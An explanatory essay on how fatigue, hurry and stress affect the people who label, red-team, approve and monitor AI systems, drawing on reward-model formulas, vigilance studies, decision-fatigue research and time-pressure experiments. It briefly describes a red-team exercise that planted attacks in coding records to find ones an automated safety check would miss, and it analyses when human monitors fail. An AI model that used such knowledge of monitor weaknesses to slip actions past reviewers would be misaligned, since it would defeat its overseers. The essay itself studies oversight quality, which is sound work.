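# Fatigue, Time Pressure and Stress in the People Who Evaluate AI

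## What human evaluators do and what their records leave out

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to compare answers, look for faults, approve actions and watch systems at work, and they treat the resulting judgments as evidence about the AI. But someone who is in the eighth hour of a shift, working against a timer or afraid of losing their job may judge an answer differently than they would if rested and unhurried. Although psychologists have studied fading attention for decades, there is far less evidence about people who evaluate AI, partly because the records of their work seldom note how tired, rushed or stressed they were.

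### The jobs

In preference labeling, a rater (a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs) reads a prompt and two AI responses and records which response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project at the chip company NVIDIA, in which more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 comparisons. The preceding conversation averaged about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so raters typically had to read about a thousand words before choosing. The instructions encouraged them to check facts online and forbade them from asking a language model for help.

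Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which the safety startup Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real records of coding work, looking for ones that an automated safety check would miss. A red-teamer has to invent the attack and often has to decide whether it succeeded, and fatigue or distress could change how they do either task.

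A reviewer approves or monitors what an AI system does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests and face dozens or hundreds of such security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on several of Anthropic's plans, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

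Monitoring is the job with the least clear boundaries. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately watching an AI system's operation and outputs and intervening when they see a risk. One of its examples is a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool that flags bleeding in brain scans. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

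An approval takes effect at once, but a preference label goes through a much longer process, and each step removes some information about the person who gave the label.

### From a rater's screen to a reward model

Suppose a rater in the NVIDIA project reads two answers to a chemistry question and thinks the second is a little better. The screen offers six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no option for a tie, plus a seventh choice if neither response is valid. The rater picks +1 and writes a sentence or two of justification. Three other people judge the same pair and choose +1, +2 and −2. Wang and colleagues drop the −2, keep the three scores that agree most (+1, +1 and +2), and round their average to +1. They discard the whole comparison if the three closest scores lie more than two points apart, and they leave out ties when training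 their reward models.

A reward model is a model that learns from preference labels to score responses. Developers differ in how much of the grading they pass on to it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual practice of reducing the grades to a binary signal: one response counts as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

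P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to the two responses to the same prompt. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is the constant 2.718…, and it turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability is 73% if A scores one point higher than B and 95% if A scores three points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

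Training works backwards from the recorded choices to the scores. Lambert gives the model's penalty for each comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 if the response the rater chose scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. Developers then use the resulting scores to train the AI itself, which becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well.

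The formula has no term for the rater. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of two fixed scores, so if a person would choose A in the morning and B at night, the difference counts as noise. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert objects to this model on general grounds, arguing that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing. A later section adds the rater's state to the formula and shows what changes.

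### State, trait, condition and disagreement

Rater state is a rater's temporary condition while judging, such as alertness, hurry or stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate it from relatively stable traits, such as beliefs and cultural background, and from external working conditions. Working conditions include hours, timers, pay, monitoring and the content that raters have to look at. Drowsiness at the end of an eight-hour shift is a state, while the shift itself is a working condition. Some people will get through the shift without becoming drowsy, so a record of its length doesn't show whether a particular rater was drowsy.

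Conditions can also change labels without making raters tired or anxious. In the NVIDIA data, scores from one labeling company, Scale AI, cluster around a firm "better" for one response or the other, while those from another, Translated, cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's raters had easier prompts.

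Even alert people with plenty of time often prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about AI responses to everyday prompts and found large differences in preference within every country.

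In a dataset, a sincere minority opinion and a tired person's slip look alike, since each is a label that differs from the others. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA filter out comparisons with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or raters may have missed something important, but the filter can't distinguish between these causes. If three raters are tired in the same way and therefore agree, the filter keeps their label. Having the same person judge the same pair in two different states would separate the effect of the rater's state from that of their values, but ordinary labeling projects have little reason to pay for this.

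### What the records contain

A hidden variable affects the recorded judgments but is not itself recorded. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formalizes a closely related idea in machine learning. It uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or lapses in rationality. The value u(a, z) that a rater places on a response depends on the response a and on an unseen z, and the data show only choices averaged over the values z happened to take.

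Their definition is wider, and the difference matters in practice. A timestamp that is saved in the data file but never given to the reward model is hidden context for the model. An analyst can still use it to check whether labels changed late in the day, which would be impossible if nobody had saved it.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference data available to researchers usually includes the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, often timestamps, and sometimes rater IDs. It usually lacks time on task, breaks, workload, the content raters saw earlier and the support available to them.

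Some datasets record a little more. LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two AI responses, released 33,000 conversations from 2023 with an anonymized user ID and a timestamp for each. A larger release from LMArena (2025) includes a session ID and the position of each vote within its session, and the longest session had 118 votes. Position is a poor measure of tiredness, though, because each new vote also comes after a longer conversation. MultiPref includes the time raters spent on their annotations, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). This is useful, but raters may take longer because they are being careful or because they are distracted.

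Records of working hours are rarer still. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset project with 30 full-time raters, reports that they worked eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, for an estimated 8.56 to 10.23 US dollars an hour. It gives this schedule for the group as a whole, not the hour of the day in which a rater produced each label. Companies may keep fuller logs in private. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and lists how raters' workplace context affects what they produce among its open questions.

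### Two ways to miss a bad case

Even good records can mislead if they contain only one measure of performance. If a reviewer used to catch 84% of an agent's bad actions and now catches 69%, the drop alone does not show that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, explains why. Each case gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Bad cases give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some sound cases seem worse than some bad ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe performance with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression from bad cases and the average from sound ones. It is usually expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the impressions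 spread. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the reviewer objects. A stricter criterion here means that the reviewer needs more evidence to object, and so is easier on the AI.

| Reviewer | d′ | Criterion | Bad cases caught | False alarms on sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | Neutral | 84% | 16% |
| Slower to object | 2 | Stricter | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell cases apart | 1 | Neutral | 69% | 31% |

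With d′ = 2, a neutral criterion lies halfway between the two averages, one standard deviation from each. Since 84% of a bell curve lies above a point one standard deviation below its middle, the catch rate is 84%. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation lowers both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If the averages move closer together instead, the catch rate falls and the false-alarm rate rises. An analyst can calculate d′ from the two rates using d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage back into standard deviations.

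The second and third reviewers in the table need different remedies. The second can still tell good cases from bad as well as ever but needs a reason to object more often, perhaps clearer instructions about the consequences of missing a bad case. The same instructions would do harm if given to the third reviewer, who has a d′ of 1 and would have to object to half of all sound cases to catch 84% of the bad ones again. That reviewer needs rest, more time or better information.

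Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this framework to human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to overseers that are themselves language models. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that the framework can't distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity when false alarms start near zero, because they have no room to fall. This problem probably affects permission requests. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of them, and if nearly all the commands are safe, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above 3%.

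With preference labels, a rater chooses between two responses rather than objecting to one, so sensitivity means the ability to pick the better response, and the criterion means a lean toward one kind of response regardless of its quality. Some leans are easy to check. The average score in the NVIDIA data is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so its raters had almost no overall preference for whichever response came first. That average would not reveal a lean toward longer or more flattering answers.

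### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about rater state rests on four claims:

1. Evaluators' states vary in real work.
2. Those states change judgments.
3. The changes do not cancel out when developers combine many judgments.
4. What remains is large enough to alter a trained model or a safety decision.

All four premises have to hold, and evidence for one does little to support the others. An experiment that keeps volunteers awake all night provides evidence about the second premise, but not about whether paid raters ever get that tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk support the first premise mainly with reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank preferences is limited.

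The third premise matters most for preference labels. A large enough dataset will mostly average out tired raters' random errors, but more data will not help if tiredness pushes many of them toward the same kind of answer. When a reviewer approves a single dangerous command, no other judgments can cancel the mistake, so the argument needs only the other three premises. The fourth premise has the weakest support where trained models are concerned. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the effect is plausible but offer only illustrative figures for its size.

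## Fatigue: fading attention and the dispute over decision fatigue

The second of the four premises, that a person's state changes their judgments, has been studied the longest, and most of that research is about fatigue. The everyday word "tired" covers nearly all kinds of fatigue, but the evidence is far better for some kinds than for others.

### Kinds of tiredness

| Term | Meaning | An evaluator it fits |
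|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | A pull toward falling asleep, from lost sleep or the hour of the night | A rater who slept three hours nods over the first comparison of the day |
| Mental fatigue | Tiredness and a growing wish to stop after long, effortful thinking | A well-rested rater who has enjoyed six hours of checking chemistry answers cannot face another |
| Boredom | Lack of interest in the task at hand | Ten minutes into a batch of near-identical greetings, a wide-awake rater is thinking about dinner |
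| Burnout | Exhaustion and detachment from a job that build up over months | A rater comes back rested from two weeks' holiday and still doesn't care whether the labels are right |
| Vigilance decrement | A fall in detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task increases | A reviewer who feels fine catches a bad command in minute 5 of watching a log and misses a similar one in minute 40 |
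| Decision fatigue | The disputed idea that making many decisions worsens later ones | After ruling on 80 permission requests, a user starts accepting the default; a colleague who spent the same hours reading code still weighs each request |

The last two rows describe changes in performance, which can happen without the rater feeling tired. Burnout lasts too long to count as a rater state in the sense used here, though it may make some states more likely.

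*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a general readiness to react from vigilance, defined as the ability to monitor one's surroundings for rare but critical events. A reviewer deep in conversation with a colleague may be fully alert but not be monitoring the log on the screen at all.

Sleepiness has the least controversial effects. In a standard test, people press a key as soon as a timer appears, and researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reports that both partial and total sleep loss have moderate to large effects on this test, even in three-minute versions. But the test measures reaction time, so the results may not carry over to judging a thousand words of text.

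### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that, and Mackworth recommended half-hour limits on such work.

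He also tried to stop the decline. Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate it. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A later experimenter interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

The effect of the telephone call is hard to explain if watching drains a supply of attention, because a short conversation gives people little rest. The effect of feedback is hard to explain for the same reason. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an 18-minute experiment in which some people got periodic feedback and others got none, but both groups did the same work for the same length of time. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell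 by 1.09 standard deviations (of the individual changes) without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

### Stricter, less sensitive or not looking

A fall in detection can come from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or both. In 1963 two pairs of researchers disagreed about which occurs during long watches. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment.

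For a while, the conflict seemed to be explained by event rate, the number of items, good or bad, that a person has to judge per minute. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen to sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Everyone became less willing to report a target over 45 minutes, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had both the fast rate and the memory comparison. A reviewer who checks a quick stream of agent actions against a policy held in memory is probably closest to that group.

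In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many slow ones. The average drop was 0.71 on a standardized scale. This did not settle the matter in favor of lost sensitivity, because people on long watches raise very few false alarms.

When a reviewer raises no false alarms, starting to require more evidence before flagging a command can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 sound commands in a session and catches 84% of bad commands at first and 69% an hour later, with no false alarms either time. The formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero, so analysts often count zero as half an alarm, here 0.25%. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3. A reviewer whose true d′ stayed at 4, and whose threshold for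 flagging only rose by half a standard deviation, would usually produce the same record. The expected number of false alarms would fall from 0.27 to 0.05, which is too small a change to detect in 200 cases.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek pressed this objection in 2016 and ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. Participants looked for words that name four-legged animals. Most of the other words named ordinary objects, but one group also saw lures, which named animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the fall disappeared but the shift to a stricter criterion remained. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either sensitivity or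 the criterion. Klein and Feltmate accept that sensitivity can falsely appear to fall when there are few false alarms, but they think rejecting the loss in all vigilance tasks goes too far.

Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that the observer may have stopped looking. Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which gives a d′ of 2. If their mind wanders for a fifth of the session, the rates fall to 67% and 13%. An analyst who knows only those totals would calculate a d′ of about 1.6 and a stricter criterion, even though the reviewer performed as well as ever while looking.

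In newer studies, researchers try to separate the three by varying how obvious the signal is. Someone who is watching should catch nearly every obvious signal, so misses on those point to lapses, whereas lost sensitivity makes it harder to tell signals from similar non-signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence of all three. Most later studies no longer include lost sensitivity among the causes. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, trace the decline to bias, lapses and guessing, and Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reach a similar conclusion with a different task. The evidence so far favors strictness and lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, don't expect any single explanation to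 prevail.

Almost all of these tasks use faint lights, tones or small displacements on a screen. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* studied a cognitive monitoring task, which is closer to what evaluators do. Lapses also became more frequent over time in that task, but the effects on people's responses were modest and partly canceled out.

### Experts who set their own pace

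Volunteers in laboratory vigilance tests know that missing a signal has no serious consequences. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 indexed papers on the vigilance decrement but only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. Among those four, a brief wartime report on radar operators found a decline, while a study of 16 radar operators found none. In another, airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many planted threats as those who worked 20 minutes.

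Their own study followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 women's mammograms in a row, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. In one arm of the trial, the two experts who read each batch went through it in opposite orders. Both showed the same trends, so easier cases toward the end can't explain them.

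The researchers interpreted this as a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity. The change did no visible harm because the experts had been calling back many women with minimal signs of cancer. In an earlier Norwegian study of 610,000 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and correctly detected cancers fell by 5%. A reviewer of AI actions who already objects to very little would be more likely to miss something if their criterion for objecting became stricter. The English experts also chose when to take a break, which a rater with a fixed shift and a quota may not be able to do.

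### The parole judges

Decision fatigue is a different claim, because it is supposed to affect people who are actively judging case after case. The most famous evidence for it is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. That share fell gradually to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal.

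Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier option of refusing, which leaves the prisoner where they are. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2, and written decisions to grant were nearly twice as long. They also argued that nobody could have arranged the cases to produce the pattern, because the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judges did not know the details of the next case when they decided to take a break.

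Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and offered another explanation for the downward trend in parole approvals. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they are less likely to get parole anyway. Judges also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained after they controlled for legal representation.

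Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found the effect suspiciously large. A fall in the grant rate from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. He simulated a judge who never tires, decides every case on its merits and avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before lunch. With five minutes left, 12% of the cases that would end in a grant are short enough to start, against 46% of those that would end in a refusal. Since 36% of all cases end in a grant, only about 13% of the cases the judge still starts would end in one. The simulated curve looks much like the real one.

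The simulation shows only that the pattern could arise without fatigue. It assumes that the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, which Glöckner admits is a fairly strong assumption. A weaker version of the pattern appears even without this foresight, because Danziger and colleagues dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. Still, the same problem could affect plots of a rater's labels against their position in a shift, since raters who put off long items until after a break would produce a curve that looks like fatigue.

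### Ego depletion and the prescribing studies

The theory behind the parole study, called ego depletion, holds that self-control and effortful choice draw on a limited mental reserve. It has replicated poorly. Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, acknowledge that several preregistered tests have failed to reproduce the effect, and they describe a shift toward explanations based on motivation and attention. They still treat decision fatigue as real based on 23 studies, many of which infer it from the time of day or the length of a session.

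*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. The researchers predicted that doctors would drift toward the choice that takes less effort, prescribing more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer preventive drugs that need explaining. As predicted, for every 15 further patients in a day, the odds of a prescription rose by 8.7% for antibiotics and fell by 21.9% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25% for osteoporosis drugs. But opioid prescribing showed no significant change, and prescribing of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

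Maier and colleagues measured fatigue only by a patient's place in the day's queue. They adjusted for age, sex, season and several other factors, but do not list the reason for the visit among them. If people with sudden infections tend to get the late appointments, antibiotic prescribing would rise through the day even if fatigue had no effect.

### The Swedish nurses

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a study to avoid this problem. They used records from 1177, a Swedish telephone service where specialized nurses rate on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needs to be seen. Calls reach the nurses in an essentially random order. The researchers developed their methods on 203,100 earlier judgments, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered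 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

They made two comparisons. The first compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and take calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and handled four. The second compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using busy stretches with at least five calls on each side of the break.

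Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating they most often gave to that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe. The last column below gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted effect.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
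|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Personal default | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Urgency | +0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before and after breaks | Personal default | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before and after breaks | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

All four results favor no effect. In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think a changing mix of callers probably explains this difference, which a careless researcher could have published as decision fatigue.

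The Bayes factors make the case look stronger than it is. Their size depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis allows for. The stated analysis allowed for very large effects, which counts against the alternative whenever the real effect is small. If the analysis had assumed effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the urgency result for overlapping shifts would be roughly neutral. The intervals are a safer guide, and for urgency they rule out effects much above 0.10 standard deviations, which is half of what the researchers had set out to detect and a small fraction of what the parole study reported.

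The nurses' records contain no correct answers either. If tired nurses made more mistakes but rated calls too high about as often as too low, the average urgency would not change. So the study is mainly evidence against a systematic shift, the kind of error that averaging would not remove from a large set of preference labels. It is weaker evidence that tired nurses judge as accurately as fresh ones.

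### Effort withheld

Andersson and colleagues took their predictions from rational inattention, a theory from economics that offers a rival to the idea of an emptying reserve. Finding things out improves a decision but costs effort, so a sensible person stops looking when the next bit of information is no longer worth its price. Fatigue raises the price. The person then looks at less and leans more on what they already expected. For a reviewer who can refuse or approve a request, the standard version of the theory gives:

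P(refuse) / P(approve) = (q(refuse) / q(approve)) × e^(Δ/λ)

Here q is how often the reviewer makes each choice overall, Δ is how much better it would be to refuse this particular request, and λ is how much effort attention takes. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests and faces a dangerous one with Δ = 5 will refuse it 82% of the time if λ is 1, but only 27% of the time if λ is 2. This calculation holds the overall approval rate fixed, though in the full theory it would change too.

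The two accounts suggest different remedies. An exhausted reviewer needs rest, while one who is withholding effort should recover as soon as the task becomes easier to attend to or the stakes go up. In the example, doubling Δ restores the 82%. Mackworth's telephone call and his feedback fit the second account better. So do recent experiments that Lupiáñez and colleagues summarize, in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. Urging may have failed because it made attention neither easier nor more rewarding.

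On this theory, the Swedish result means either that six hours of calls barely increased the effort nurses needed to concentrate, or that they found the effort worthwhile because a caller might be sick. If the second explanation is right, the result may not carry over to AI evaluation, because a rater comparing two chatbot answers about holiday plans has much less at stake.

### Which evaluation jobs resemble which

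Watching an agent's log for a rare bad action is watch-keeping, especially if the system sets the pace and the reviewer doesn't have to respond. Reviewers will probably start to miss more bad actions within the first half hour, and a reminder is unlikely to prevent this. The size of the decline is uncertain because the effects in cognitive tasks are modest and researchers found no decline in a number of real workplaces.

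Preference labeling looks more like nurse triage. Every item requires an active judgment on a graded scale, and the person usually controls how long to spend on it. So we can't assume that labels from the seventh hour of an ordinary shift lean a different way from labels from the first, and a chart of ratings by time of day would be poor evidence that they do. But the nurses were trained specialists who handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, with software to guide them. The study didn't test raters who get through far more items for low pay, or anyone who has hardly slept.

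Permission requests fall between the two and are perhaps closest to mammograms, since each needs an answer and few are bad. The most likely change over a long session is that reviewers grow more reluctant to object, and approval fatigue, the habit of approving repeated requests without examining them, could add to this. Inventing new attacks, the creative half of red-teaming, is unlike any of these jobs, and research on clock-watching, judges and nurses offers little guidance about how fatigue affects it.

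## Time pressure, stress and perceived threat

A rater who calls a day's work "high pressure" might mean that a timer was running, that their heart was pounding or that they expected trouble from a manager. These often occur together, but not always, and they don't all affect judgment in the same way.

### Three states that can occur apart

Time pressure means having, or feeling one has, less time than a judgment needs. Stress is the body and mind's reaction to a demand that seems greater than a person can cope with. During stress, adrenaline rises quickly and the hormone cortisol rises more slowly. Perceived threat is a person's belief that harm is likely, whether physical, social or to their livelihood.

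Time pressure, stress and perceived threat can occur separately. An experienced rater with 40 seconds for each comparison may skim the answers calmly. Another rater may have a whole afternoon for ten comparisons but be badly stressed while waiting for news of a parent in hospital. A reviewer can be rested, unhurried and calm, and still have a strong reason to approve a product launch because they believe the last person to delay one lost their job over it.

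Researchers distinguish stress, anxiety and fear in different ways. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* (Robinson, Vytal and colleagues, 2013) defines anxiety as the response to a prolonged, unpredictable threat and fear as the response to an acute, predictable one. It reviews experiments that use threat of shock, in which volunteers do a task knowing that an occasional electric shock could come at any moment, then repeat it knowing they are safe. Some researchers count these as stress experiments, while others leave them out of reviews of stress because they think the threat produces anxiety instead.

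### Stopping sooner

The drift-diffusion model is a standard way to describe a hurried choice between two options. In the model, a person gathers evidence and keeps a running total, which starts at zero. The total climbs toward the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise moves it up and down. The person chooses the right answer if the total reaches +a first and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. Someone in a hurry can move these boundaries closer together, so that they decide on less evidence.

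If the variance of the noise grows by one in each unit of time, then:

P(correct) = σ(2va)

Here σ is the same sigmoid function that turns score differences into probabilities in a reward model. A total of +a is e^(2va) times as probable when the evidence drifts upward at rate v as when it drifts downward at the same rate. A person who always stops when the total reaches +a or −a will therefore be right with odds of e^(2va) to 1, and applying the sigmoid to the logarithm of those odds, 2va, gives the probability of being right.

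The average decision time is a × (2P − 1) / v, where P is the probability of being correct. The numerator is the average total at the moment of choice, and v is the average amount the total grows per unit of time. The units are arbitrary.

| Rater | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Unhurried, with weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

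The hurried rater is 15 percentage points less accurate than the unhurried one but takes about 70% less time. A company could use the savings to buy three hurried labels instead of one careful one and take the majority answer. If errors in the three labels were independent, the majority would be right 82% of the time, which is still worse than one unhurried rater. The third rater has the same accuracy as the hurried one, but because evidence accumulates slowly. This might happen because the answers are hard to tell apart or because the rater is distracted, and a longer deadline would not necessarily help.

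In the model, a rater's bias toward one kind of answer is a starting total that already favors it. Suppose two responses are equally good, so the drift is zero, but one is longer, and the rater's first impression starts the total at 0.25 in its favor. The chance of choosing the longer response is (a + 0.25)/(2a), which is 62.5% with the boundary at 1 and 75% with the boundary at 0.5. In this example, hurry doubles the effect of an existing bias, from 12.5 to 25 percentage points above an even split, because the rater gathers less evidence that could outweigh the first impression. If many hurried raters share that first impression, collecting more of their labels will not remove the error.

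The figures are only illustrations. The model best fits quick choices in which evidence arrives at a steady rate. A rater with a thousand words to read may run out of time before starting the second response, and any resulting error would then come from missing information rather than a low boundary.

### Following bad advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues report two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendations. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used written rules to choose which of five medicines suited each patient's symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, and a less effective one scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

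Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer. A smaller group had no AI, and a fourth group got a random mixture of the three arrangements. To create time pressure, the screen showed two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but participants could keep working on the puzzle.

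In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. "Followed bad advice" in the table is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants ended up agreeing with.

| AI recommendation | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
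| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

People who saw the recommendation from the start worked almost twice as fast under the timers and scored only 0.03 points less per puzzle. The AI's advice alone would have scored 0.70, so accepting more of it barely lowered the average. But they also accepted many more of the AI's wrong recommendations, which a human checker is there to catch. Measuring only speed and average accuracy would hide this problem and make the timers look successful.

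Swaroop and colleagues explain this as anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but stop sooner when they are short of time. The drift-diffusion model gives the same result. If a wrong recommendation starts the total at −0.25, narrowing the boundaries from ±1 to ±0.5 raises the error rate of a rater with a drift of 1 from 21% to 54%. Without the recommendation, the error rate would rise only from 12% to 27%.

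An earlier study by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop's team discuss, fits this account, although its result seems to contradict it. Participants gave their own answer first, so that answer was their starting point, and when they had less time to revise it, they usually relied on the AI less.

In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, the share of bad advice followed rose only from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which could be chance. Unaided scores did not fall (0.58 without timers, 0.59 with them). The drop from 0.66 to 0.51 in the larger experiment, which came from its smallest group, may therefore overstate the effect.

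The result seems to have been weaker partly because people who began without a timer and then had a timed block kept up their faster pace after the timer was removed. Their state, or at least the habits that came with it, had persisted. If the same happens in labeling work, a company that removes the timer for one trial batch will underestimate the timer's effect.

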